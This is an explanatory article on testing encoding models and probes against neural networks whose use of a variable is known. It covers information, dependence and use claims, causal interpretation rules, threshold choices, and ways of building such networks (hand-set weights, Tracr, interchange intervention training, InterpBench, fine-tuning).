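# Testing Encoding Models on Neural Networks Whose Use of a Variable Is Known

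## What an encoding test claims and why it needs networks with known answers

An encoding model is a regression that predicts the inner activity of a brain or an artificial neural network from a description of the situation the system is responding to. An artificial network turns an input, such as a recording of speech, into an output, such as a transcript, through a series of layers. For each input, every inner layer computes a list of numbers called the hidden activations. A world variable is a property of the situation behind the input, such as who is speaking or whether the sentence is in the past tense. An encoding model predicts the activations from world variables, while a decoding probe predicts a world variable from the activations.

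Researchers use encoding models to find out what a network has learned. They fit the regression on some inputs and score it on others. If the score is high enough, they conclude that the layer holds information about the variable or make the stronger claim that the network relies on it. Either conclusion can be wrong. To find out how often, researchers plant a variable, which means they build a network in which they already know the variable's role, and then run the test as if they did not. Laboratories validate blood tests similarly, using samples they have prepared themselves.

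### Origin in neuroscience

The method comes from the study of the senses, where experimenters presented stimuli and predicted the responses of recorded neurons. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) trace this work back to at least 1981 and describe its move to brain scanning, which measures voxels, or small blocks of tissue. Their main example is a 2008 experiment in which people looked at many grey-scale photographs of natural scenes. The experimenters described each photograph by a large set of Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches that differ in position, orientation and fineness. They used linear regression to fit a set of weights on these patches for each voxel, then used the weighted sums to predict the voxel's response to photographs not used in the fitting. The regression tested the hypothesis expressed by the choice of wavelets. When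 the same group later described the photographs by scene category instead, the new model predicted about as well, but for different voxels. Wavelets did best in early visual areas, and categories did best at higher stages.

Researchers applied decoding to artificial networks before they applied encoding. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) dates the first use of decoding on these networks to several 2016 papers and notes that the vast majority of probes since then had been decoders. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) later applied encoding regression to models of speech and text.

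### What each direction can show

Encoding and decoding models work about equally well for testing only whether a layer contains any information about a variable, because a reliable prediction in either direction shows that the two are statistically related. But a decoder uses only the parts of the activations that help it predict the variable. Suppose one faint unit in a layer is devoted to whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A decoder can read that unit without error, although the unit accounts for almost none of the layer's activity. An encoding model would score near zero for the layer as a whole, because it measures the share of the activity that can be predicted from the variable. Every encoding score is a share of the same activity, so a researcher can also compare the scores of two quite different variables, which decoding accuracies do not allow.

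Naselaris and colleagues saw a larger advantage in encoding models. An encoding model that accounted for all the explainable activity of a brain region would amount to a complete list of what the region represents, whereas a perfect decoder for one variable would not show how many others could be decoded. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, are more cautious because many different sets of variables can yield the same predictions. A linear model that predicts activity from the width and height of a rectangle does exactly as well with their sum and difference, so its success cannot show which pair the system encodes. Most encoding models penalize large weights, which reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of treating a good fit as confirmation of the chosen variables.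 They also warn that even a bad model can explain a significant amount of variance, especially if it has many fitted parameters.

### Held-out R²

The usual score is R², computed on inputs that the fitting procedure never saw:

R² = 1 − SSres / SStot

SStot, the total sum of squares, adds up the squared distances between each activation and the average activation. SSres, the residual sum of squares, adds up the squared distances between each activation and the model's prediction. If the total is 200 and the residual is 150, the model accounts for a quarter of the variance and R² is 0.25. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data, the score can fall below zero if the model's predictions are worse than guessing the average.

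Researchers split the data because a regression also fits chance patterns. With as many adjustable weights as examples, it can reproduce the examples exactly even if its variables are random numbers, but it will then predict new data poorly. The Gallant Lab, which did much to develop the method, gives this reason for a separate test set in its *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework*. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a second benefit for decoders that also holds for encoders. A wrong assumption in the model, such as linearity, worsens its predictions on independent data, so it tends to produce a missed finding rather than a spurious one.

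How far an encoding model's score generalizes depends on what was new about the test data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli from the same population, and stimuli from a different population. Testing on new measurements of the same stimuli is informative in a brain, where the same picture evokes a slightly different response each time. An artificial network that runs without randomness returns the same activations for the same input, so the test set must contain new inputs. Because these activations contain no noise, all their variance can be explained, whereas noise in a brain scan caps the achievable score below 1.

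Splitting the data removes accidents of the sample. It does nothing about a relation that holds in both halves for the wrong reason.

### Absent, carried and used

In a café, a waiter writes each order on a slip, and a cook who never sees the customers works from the slips. In this analogy, the slip stands for the hidden activations and the dish for the output. The world variable is whether the customer is a child.

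A child orders a meal in each of three cafés, and the variable is whether the customer is a child. In the first café, the waiter writes down only the order. The slip would be the same for an adult, so the variable is absent. In the second, the waiter adds the word "child" for whoever lays the table, and the cook ignores it. The variable is carried but unused for the dish, though it would count as used if the output under study were the cutlery. In the third, the slips look the same as in the second, but the variable is used because the cook reads the word and makes a smaller portion.

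An encoding model uses only data on the customers and the slips. Given the same customers, the second and third cafés produce identical slips, so any score computed from these data is also identical. No R² threshold, however strict, can distinguish a variable that is carried from one that is used, because the difference is in what the kitchen does with the slips.

The first café has a different problem, which is that a variable can predict the slips even though it is absent. Suppose that half the customers are children, and that 80% of the children and 20% of the adults order pasta. A slip counts as 1 if it has pasta on it and 0 if not. Half of all slips are then 1s, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A regression on age group alone predicts 0.8 for a child and 0.2 for an adult, which leaves a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each group. R² is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Next week's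 customers have the same tastes, so the held-out score will also be about 0.36.

Neuroscientists are well aware that a system can carry information without using it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that explained variance shows that information is present, and that calling the information a representation also claims that other parts of the brain read it. The review *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives as the main criticism of decoding that the decoded features may have no causal link to the system's function. In work on artificial networks by Ravichander and colleagues (2020), which Ivanova and colleagues cite, probes could decode a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, a sign that a network may carry information its task does not require.

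### When a score supports a causal claim

All three states are causal claims about whether changing the variable would change the activations, and whether that would in turn change the output. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal claims an encoding or decoding result can support. They count one thing as a cause of another if setting the first from outside changes the distribution of the second.

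Their rules depend on whether the experimental condition comes before the measured activity, as a stimulus does, or after it, as a response does. In a network, the world variable corresponds to the stimulus and the output corresponds to the response. A feature of the activity, such as one unit, is relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition. It is relevant in decoding if it helps predict the condition when all the other features are available.

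| Encoding | Decoding | If the condition is a stimulus, the feature is | If the condition is a response, the feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | not tested | an effect of it | possibly a cause of it |
| irrelevant | not tested | not an effect | not a cause |
| not tested | either result | undetermined | undetermined |
| relevant | relevant | an effect, direct or indirect | possibly a cause |
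| relevant | irrelevant | an indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| irrelevant | relevant | not an effect, but useful context | not a cause, but useful context |
| irrelevant | irrelevant | neither effect nor context | neither cause nor context |

The first row gives the only positive causal conclusion that a single model supports. If a stimulus and a unit vary together, then the stimulus affects the unit, the unit affects the stimulus, or some third thing affects both. An experimenter who assigns the stimulus by coin toss rules out the last two. In the café, the experimenter would script the orders and toss a coin to decide whether a child or an adult actor reads each one. Age and pasta would no longer be correlated, and the score of 0.36 would drop to zero.

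Decoding does not support such a conclusion, even when the stimulus is randomised. Suppose one unit mixes the stimulus with interference and a second contains only the interference. The second unit helps a decoder, which can subtract it from the first, although the stimulus has no effect on it. That is the "context" in the table. Conversely, if the stimulus drives one unit and that unit drives another, the stimulus affects the second unit, but the second adds nothing to what can be decoded from the first. Experimenters also cannot randomise responses, so a unit may vary with the response merely because some other unit drives both.

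An encoding test with a randomised variable can therefore distinguish an absent variable from one that is carried or used, but not a carried variable from a used one. Adding a second model that relates activations to the output supports only the conclusion "possibly a cause". A stronger conclusion requires changing the activations and observing the output, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas also recommend for brains where it is feasible.

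Most studies of trained networks lack even the randomised variable. They use existing recordings or texts, in which speakers also differ in accent, microphone and choice of words. The rules also assume that the researcher can establish without error whether two things are related, and Weichwald and colleagues acknowledge that practice falls well short of this. Calling a feature irrelevant means treating the failure to find a relation as evidence that none exists, and more data may overturn that conclusion. A linear regression detects only linear relations. Inferring causes from data also requires that no two influences cancel exactly.

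Weichwald and colleagues tried their rules on electrical recordings from the scalps of 17 men, who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Activity in all six brain sources they examined varied with the instruction, but only two sources were relevant in decoding. Under the rule in the fifth row of the table, the other four responded to the instruction only indirectly. The only available check on this result was that it agrees with the roles neuroscientists commonly assign to those areas.

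### Why an ordinary network gives no error rates

An artificial network is far easier to inspect than a brain because researchers can read every activation and alter every weight. But in ordinary training they choose only the data and the objective, not what each layer learns. Suppose an encoding test finds speaker identity in a network trained only to transcribe speech. The test would give the same score whether the network represents who is speaking or the speakers in the test recordings happened to favour different words, as the children favoured pasta.

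A test's false positive rate is the share of networks lacking the property it is meant to detect that nevertheless test positive. Its false negative rate is the share of networks with the property that test negative. Computing either rate requires knowing which networks have the property, and for ordinary networks, finding that out would require another test whose error rates nobody has measured. Judging results by whether they match expectations is worse, because a method then gets credit for confirming what people already believed. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of interpretability methods, raises this concern about evaluations that reward plausible narratives, and avoids the problem by training models to follow a known decision tree.

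Encoding regressions have produced errors that researchers could detect only because they already knew the correct answer. Neuroscientists often predict brain recordings from the activations of several artificial networks and take the best predictor as the best model of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this practice by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. There was no measurement noise, and one of the six candidate architectures matched the target's. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one scored highest for several layers of three of the target networks. One of these targets was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, meaning connections that feed activity back into earlier steps. A researcher who trusted the scores would have mistaken it for CORnet-S, which does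 have them, and wrongly reported feedback.

The known answer in that study was an architecture, so its errors do not apply to claims about world variables. Testing those claims requires networks built so that the variable is absent from some, present but unused in others, and used in the rest. A positive result on a network that carries the variable without using it is correct if the researcher claims only that the variable is present in the activations, but it is a false positive if the researcher claims that the network uses it.

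## Deciding what the true answer is

An error rate is meaningful only once the researcher has decided what a positive result claims. "This layer represents the speaker's identity" could mean any of three things. The information claim is that the activations and the speaker's identity are statistically related, so knowing one helps predict the other. The dependence claim is that a different speaker would have produced different activations. The use claim is that this change in the activations would also have changed the output.

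If the use claim is true of a variable, the dependence claim is true of it too, and dependence almost always produces a statistical relation. But a statistical relation does not imply dependence, and dependence does not imply use.

Theorists of representation also separate information from use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires among other things that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that information can be relevant to a system's goals, and in a format later stages could process, and still have no effect on behaviour. Neither scheme treats dependence as a separate claim, but encoding tests have to, because an absent variable can still predict the activations, as age predicted the pasta orders.

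In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. The estimand is an association for the information claim, and the effect of an intervention (setting the variable from outside) for the other two. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only by convention, so the study measures loose wording rather than false findings.

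*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme example of the gap between what a probe can decode and what a network has learned to compute. The experimenters passed 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. A simple decoding probe still had some success in telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, because the activations still depend on the words, and the words are related to the sentiment. The probe's success can support the claim that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not the claim that the network learned to compute it.

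### An example network

Consider a network with ten hidden activations, h1 to h10, and four world variables. The variables z and u are independent of each other, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variable a correlates with z at 0.6 but never enters the network. The variable n is unrelated to everything else. The activations are:

h1 = 2z + noise

h2 = u + noise

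h3 to h10 = noise only

Each noise term has variance 0.5 and is independent of the other noise terms and of all four variables. The noise stands for other features of the input, since the network adds no noise. The output is h1.

For example, z might be the cloud cover in a satellite photograph and a that day's umbrella sales, which rise with cloud cover but do not affect the photograph. To get the right correlation, the builder sets a = 0.6z + 0.8e, where e is another independent normal variable with variance 1.

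### Defining dependence by intervention

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, define the true importance of a variable as the share of a layer's variance that an intervention on the variable accounts for:

true importance of z = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H)

H is the list of activations, and do(z) means setting z to a chosen value for every input. E[H | do(z)] is the average of the activations after that change, taken over everything else that varies. The outer Var measures how much this average varies as z runs through its usual range of values. The denominator is the variance of the activations when nobody intervenes. Because H is a list, both variances are summed over all the activations.

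In the example, setting z to 1 makes the average of h1 equal to 2, and setting it to −1 makes the average −2. The averages of the other nine activations stay at 0. The average of h1 is therefore 2z, which has a variance of 4. The denominator is the total variance of the ten activations, which is 10. This includes 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 from h1, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from h2, and 0.5 from each of the other eight. The true importance of z is 4/10, or 40%. The same calculation gives 10% for u, and noise accounts for the remaining 50%.

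A variable with no causal path into the input has a true importance of zero, however strongly it correlates with a variable that has one, because changing such a variable leaves every activation the same. For example, buying every umbrella in town would not change any pixel of the photograph. Rane and colleagues use this reasoning in their ToyBrains experiment on simulated images, where they set the importance of 85 out of 100 variables to zero without measuring it.

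Intervening on z normally requires new inputs, but ordinary data is enough if z shares no causes with the other variables that affect the activations. Inputs where z equals 1 then resemble the other inputs in everything that z does not influence, so their average activations match the average after setting z to 1. That is, E[H | do(z)] = E[H | z].

This substitution fails for a. Days with high umbrella sales are cloudier than usual, so h1 averages 1.2 on days when a equals 1, but setting a to 1 would leave the average at 0. Treating the ordinary averages as interventional ones would put the importance of a at 14.4%, above the 10% for u, even though the network responds to u and not to a.

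The correlation alone does not show which answer is right. If a influenced z, rather than z influencing a, the data could look the same, but setting a to 1 would raise the average of h1 to 1.2, and the true importance of a would be 14.4%. In the café, age affects the slip through the order when customers choose freely, but not when the experimenter scripts the orders. Both are legitimate interventions, so the builder has to state what stays fixed. This choice makes no difference in the example network, because a influences none of the other variables, which the builder knows from having written the rule that generates a.

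The formula can also miss a real dependence, because it uses only averages. Suppose one activation were the product of z and u. It would change whenever z changed, except when u was exactly 0, but its average would be 0 for every setting of z. The formula would assign both variables zero importance for that activation. Rane and colleagues note that their measure does not assign such interactions to any single variable. Therefore, unlike a missing causal path, a calculated importance of zero does not prove that a variable is absent. A builder can get a yes-or-no answer by checking whether changing the variable alters any activation on any input.

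### The true answers for the example

Since the output equals h1, changing z changes the output. Changing u changes h2 but not the output, so the network carries u without using it. The table gives the correct answer for each variable under each claim.

| Variable | Do the activations contain information about it? | Do the activations depend on it? (true share) | Does the output depend on it through the activations? |
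|---|---|---|---|
| z | yes | yes (40%) | yes |
| u | yes | yes (10%) | no |
| a | yes | no (0%) | no |
| n | no | no (0%) | no |

Suppose a test is positive for z, u and a and negative for n. Judged as a test for information, it made no mistakes. Judged as a test for dependence, it should have been negative for a and n but was wrong about a, so its false positive rate is 50%. Judged as a test for use, it should have been negative for u, a and n but was wrong about u and a, so the same results give a false positive rate of 67%. Four variables are too few to estimate a rate, but the same arithmetic applies to thousands of networks.

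Readers of a published error rate therefore need to know which column it refers to. Rane and colleagues count a false positive when a method gives a variable appreciable importance even though the activations do not depend on it. Their results belong in the dependence column, and the numbers would be different if they had tested for information or use.

A variable's share in the dependence column doesn't show whether the network uses it. If the output equalled h2 instead of h1, the activations and all four shares would stay the same, but the network would use u, whose share is 10%, and would carry z, whose share is 40%, without using it. To measure how much the network uses each variable, a researcher can apply the same formula to the output instead of the layer. When the output equals h1, z accounts for 4/4.5, or 89%, of the output's variance, and u accounts for none.

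The words "through the activations" matter in networks where information can bypass a layer. The layer under test might then carry a variable that affects the output only through the bypass. The use claim would be false for that layer, even though the output depends on the variable.

Whether a network uses a variable also depends on which output is considered. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related objection to Harding's criteria, that including the task in the definition of representation makes the definition less general. The objection is reasonable for a general theory of what networks represent, but specifying the output is useful in a validation study. The network's builder can determine whether a variable affects one specified output, but not whether it would affect every output that someone might later attach to the layer.

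### When a correlate counts as present

Someone who only wants to know what information the activations contain can fairly object to assigning zero to a. Suppose a hospital wants to share a network's activations without disclosing its patients' incomes. The network doesn't receive income as an input, but it does receive age, which correlates with income. Anyone who obtained the activations could guess a patient's income better than chance, so a test that flagged income would give the hospital the right answer.

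Baker and colleagues defend this broad sense as legitimate. In this sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues stress that more demanding senses are not necessarily more correct and that different senses suit different research projects. But the broad sense excludes very little. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once.

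They also require that the relation not be spurious. If this rules out only chance correlations in the sample, the variable a meets the requirement, because its correlation with z will recur in new data. But a fails if the requirement rules out every relation that runs through a third variable. A researcher who makes the information claim has to choose between these readings before judging whether a positive result for a is correct.

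A narrower information claim is that a variable predicts something about the activations that the other variables on the researcher's list do not. In the example, a adds nothing once z is known, so this claim is false for a. If the researcher never recorded z, the claim becomes true, so the correct answer depends on the list as well as the network.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) shows the same effect in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each of its 32 units detects one short DNA pattern. The patterns for units 1 to 16 affect a simulated biological response, while the network's output depends on units 1 to 8 and 17 to 24. The researchers test which units carry information about the response that the rest of the layer does not. The correct answer is units 1 to 16 when they test activations, even though units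 9 to 16 do not affect the output, and units 1 to 8 when they test relevance scores, which measure how much each unit contributes to the output.

In one variation, the patterns for units 21 to 24 tend to occur together with those for units 9 to 12. The output does not depend on units 9 to 12, so their relevance scores are zero and the researchers remove them before testing. Only units 21 to 24 can then stand in for the missing information, and the study counts detecting them as correct for relevance scores. For activations, units 9 to 12 remain in the comparison, and the study counts detecting units 21 to 24 as an error.

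Even a researcher who claims only that information is present must specify what form it may take. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object in a form that a linear decoder cannot read. Similarly, if an activation were equal to z², z would determine it completely, but an encoding model that used linear regression on z would score zero. Whether that score is a false negative depends on whether the researcher claims to detect any relation or only linear ones.

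### Shares, yes-or-no answers and thresholds

The true answer to the dependence claim can be a share of variance or a plain yes or no. Shares preserve the difference between z at 40% and u at 10%, and they let a researcher measure how far an estimate is from the truth. Rane and colleagues rescale the true and estimated shares so each set sums to 1, then take half the sum of the absolute differences. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for complete disagreement.

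In the example, the rescaled true shares are 0.8 for z, 0.2 for u and 0 for both a and n. If a method returned 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0 for z, u, a and n, its error would be half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.3. A method that returned 0.5 for z and 0.5 for u would have the same error, but a researcher who cares about false alarms would much prefer it because it assigns no share to an absent variable. A single distance therefore cannot replace false positive and false negative rates.

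Those rates require yes-or-no answers, so there must be a minimum share that counts as a yes. Any minimum above zero works when the builder knows that no causal path exists. But training seldom reduces a variable's influence to exactly zero, so counting every nonzero share as a yes would class a variable with a share of 0.01% as one the network depends on. A small positive minimum avoids this, though choosing it requires judging how much influence matters for the purpose at hand.

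The effect of the minimum depends on how the activations are scaled. The calculation above used their raw variances. Rane and colleagues first rescale every activation to a variance of 1, which stops a few large activations from dominating the total. In the example, this would reduce the share of z from 40% to 8.9% and that of u from 10% to 6.7%. With a minimum of 8%, the network would count as depending on both variables if the raw variances were used, but only on z after rescaling. The size of the layer also matters. Adding ten activations of pure noise would lower the raw share of z to 27% without changing how z affects the output.

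Researchers must fix the claim, the scaling and the minimum share of variance that counts before they see any results, because otherwise they can choose the true answer that makes the test look most accurate. Suppose a test detects z but not u. If any share above zero counts, the test has missed one of two variables, a false negative rate of 50%. If the minimum is 15% of raw variance and u falls below it, u is a correct negative and the test has made no errors. Either minimum might be reasonable, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the results is no longer measuring the test's errors.

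*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position on explanations of networks in general. It holds that the right question depends on the researcher's purpose, but that once the question is chosen, finding the best answer is an objective problem. Under its proposed framework, researchers can still choose a question that favours the explanation they prefer, but they should report the choice so that readers can judge it. Psychologists went further after their field's replication crisis and adopted pre-registration, in which researchers record their planned analysis in advance.

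A validation study also needs a second threshold, the test score above which a result counts as positive. Researchers may use planted networks to choose this threshold, but the error rate on those same networks will then underestimate the test's true error rate, because the threshold was chosen to fit them. Choosing the threshold on one group of networks and measuring the error rate on another avoids this problem.

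## Building the networks and checking that they are what they should be

Once researchers have decided which claim a test is meant to establish, they need networks for which they already know whether that claim is true. They can be certain of the answer if they set every weight themselves, but the resulting network looks little like a trained one. Training a network gives a more realistic result, but researchers then have to find out what it learned. The methods below are ordered roughly from most certain to most realistic. Researchers need to check the finished network whichever method they use, because more than once a network has given the right outputs without computing them in the planned way.

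### Setting the weights by hand

The example network with the variables z, u, a and n has hand-set weights. Its builder writes the rule that generates the variables, chooses which activation responds to which variable, and calculates the true shares algebraically. Variants are easy to make, since switching the output from h1 to h2 is enough to swap the roles of z and u. The simulated DNA network in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* also has hand-set weights.

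The drawback is that nothing in such a network results from training. Training tends to spread a variable over many activations and mix it with others, and it may encode the variable in a form that a linear regression fits badly. If a test succeeds when each variable has its own activation, that shows only that it works in the easiest case.

### Compiling a program into weights

Choosing weights by hand becomes impractical for networks with several layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Its attention heads move information between tokens, its MLPs compute on each token separately, and both add their results to the stream.

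The builder writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations. Here the graph leads from the tokens to a marker for each x, and from the marker to the fraction.
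2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, using a library of hand-engineered blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every result is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacks the blocks.
6. It converts the whole design into weight matrices.

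The compiled network for this program has 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold the marker and the fraction. Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even when no later step uses them. So the stream at the last layer still records whether a token was an "a" or a "c", although the fraction does not depend on it. This provides, without extra work, a variable that the network carries but does not use.

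The builder knows what every dimension contains, but such a tidy layout could make a test look better than it is. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the activations, which mixes the variables across dimensions without losing information. A rotation preserves the squared distances from which R² is calculated, so an encoding model that uses ordinary linear regression gets exactly the same score for the layer as a whole. Only the scores of single activations change, unless the researcher first rescales every activation to a variance of 1, in which case the layer's score changes too.

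Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, as trained networks seem to do. They trained one matrix to do the compression and froze all other weights. To preserve the original computation, they penalized differences from the compiled network in the output and in every layer. The program that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But in a version with 8 dimensions, the matrix had discarded the information about which tokens were "a" or "c", a variable that the compiled network carried.

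The compressed version of a network that sorts numbers was almost always correct, but its layers matched those of the compiled network with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. The compiled network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one apparently stored it as a magnitude in a single dimension. An encoding model that describes the position by one number would fit the compressed network well and the compiled one poorly. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer exactly correct after compression. They also describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

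### Training from scratch on a known generator

In this approach, the builder controls the data instead of the weights. A program generates inputs and labels from known variables, and the builder trains an ordinary network on them. Rane and colleagues used the ToyBrains simulator, which draws 64 × 64 pixel images from sixteen attributes that set the position, colour and intensity of shapes. One attribute carried the true signal for the label. Of the 100 other variables, two influenced both image and label, thirteen only the image, three only the label, and the rest neither. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) trained a transformer on artificial sentences generated from a tree of 63 known variables.

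The generator determines which variables appear in the images, and so which ones a network could use, but not which ones it does use. Training might keep the thirteen visible but irrelevant variables in a given layer or filter them out. Rane and colleagues therefore calculated the true share of each of these variables after training, separately for every network and layer, from all 5,000 test images.

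### Training chosen activations to play chosen roles

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which gives the builder more control. The builder writes a small causal model of the task and decides in advance which activations should hold which of its variables. The builder then trains the network to respond to changes in those activations as the causal model responds to changes in the matching variables.

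For example, a causal model that adds three numbers might add the first two and then add the third. The builder picks some activations to hold the intermediate sum. During training, the network processes a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, and a source input, such as 4, 5, 6. It then processes the base input again with the chosen activations copied from the source run. The same swap in the causal model replaces the intermediate sum of 3 with 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The training procedure penalizes the network for any other output. *pyvene* (2024) describes a software library that performs such swaps and can also train a network with them.

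*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states that a penalty of zero guarantees that the causal model is a correct abstract description of the network, but warns that the results can depend on which activations the builder assigns to which variable. The guarantee covers only the assigned activations, so the rest of the network may still do something unplanned.

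Suppose the causal model is 3x + 2 and the network has three activations, only one of which is supposed to affect the output. That activation might correctly compute 3x + 2, while the other two each equal x, and the output adds one of them and subtracts the other. The output is always right, and swapping the assigned activation always has the intended effect. But swapping either of the other two also changes the output, so the network does not have the planned structure.

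Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap with a stricter version of the training, which also swaps the unassigned components and penalizes any resulting change in the output. They used it to build 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement programs compiled by Tracr. The new networks had up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needed, so that some heads could stay outside the planned computation. They trained each of the 16 main networks until, on validation data, it always agreed with the compiled program after a swap of assigned components and its output never changed after a swap of unassigned ones.

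When Gupta and colleagues switched off the extra penalty and changed nothing else, components outside the plan affected the output. With the penalty, those components had little effect, and the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. The networks are still unrealistic in that each performs a single small task and has unusually small gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training to 100% made the gradients small and so put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

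The strict penalty discourages unassigned components from affecting the output but does not stop them from varying with the input, so a variable may still be present in them. The penalty also does not apply to inputs unlike those in training.

Strict training also fails often. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs, then reloaded each network and checked it on new inputs. Of the 30, 21 did not reproduce their program's behaviour and one did not compile in time, which left eight. A validation study should report these failures, because the remaining programs may be the easier ones, and the error rates would then describe only those.

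For an encoding test, the builder also needs to know which variable each component computes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces 163 components in 84 InterpBench-type networks to the program variables they implement, an average of about two per network.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fine-tuning continues training a network that has already learned from a large general dataset. To train the network to depend on a variable, the builder makes that variable predict the label in the new data, either always or at a chosen rate. Rane and colleagues did this with skin-cancer classifiers by adding the image of a microscope lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma photographs.

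In a recent example with language models, *Pando* fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a randomly chosen decision tree. Each prompt contained ten fields, such as the brand, colour and horsepower of a car. The experimenters trained each model on 100,000 examples, worded in about 1,000 ways so that the model could not rely on the format, and tested it on a format not used in training. They kept the 720 models with more than 95% accuracy on validation data. A tree of depth one uses a single field, so the other nine are in the prompt but irrelevant to the correct answer.

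A model can reach 95% accuracy without fully following its tree. Suppose a tree uses one field for only an eighth of the inputs, and 30% of those inputs have the less common answer. A model that ignored the field and always gave the more common answer there would be wrong on 3.75% of all inputs (30% of an eighth). It would pass the accuracy requirement, and the builder would wrongly list the field as used.

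The chosen rate does not determine how much a network relies on a variable either. If a mark agrees with the label on 90% of training examples, a network may depend on it heavily when the true signal is hard to learn, but does not need it after learning the signal. Even with 100% agreement, we cannot tell from the data whether the network will use the mark or the signal, because both give the right answer every time.

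Pretraining also brings in variables that nobody planted. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested whether a probe could decode the tense of a sentence from the activations. For one type of network, the probe was right about 82% of the time when training started from pretrained word representations and about 61% when it started from random ones. Guessing would have scored 50%. So a builder who fine-tunes a language model cannot assume that a variable is absent just because the new task does not require it.

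### Making a network carry a variable without using it

Networks that carry a variable without using it are the hardest to build, because ordinary training neither encourages a network to keep the variable nor guarantees that the output ignores it. Builders use three main methods.

**A network can encode the variable in a direction that does not affect its output.** In the example network, h2 has an output weight of zero, so u can change h2 without changing the output. This is also possible when every activation has a nonzero weight. If the output is h1 + h2, adding u to h1 and subtracting it from h2 changes both activations but not their sum. When each output is a weighted sum of the activations, any layer with more activations than outputs has at least one such direction.

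This recipe can fail when there is a nonlinear step between the layer and the output. Many networks, for example, replace negative activations with zero. Suppose h1 and h2 both start at 1. If u is 0.5, they become 1.5 and 0.5, and the sum is still 2. If u is 2, they become 3 and −1, but the network replaces −1 with zero, so the sum is 3 and the output now depends on u.

Layer normalization, which most transformers have, causes a similar problem because it rescales each list of activations by its overall size. In a simplified version that divides by the list's Euclidean length, activations of 3 and 0 become 1 and 0, while 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, so writing 4 into the unused second position changes the first from 1 to 0.6. Tracr's networks avoid this problem only because they have no layer normalization. Further training can also give the direction a nonzero weight, so the builder should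 freeze the later layers or check them again.

One way to build a network that carries a variable u without using it is to train the network to produce a label from z and to report u through a separate output, then delete that second output. The remaining network has a layer that still carries u, as accurately as the deleted output needed it.

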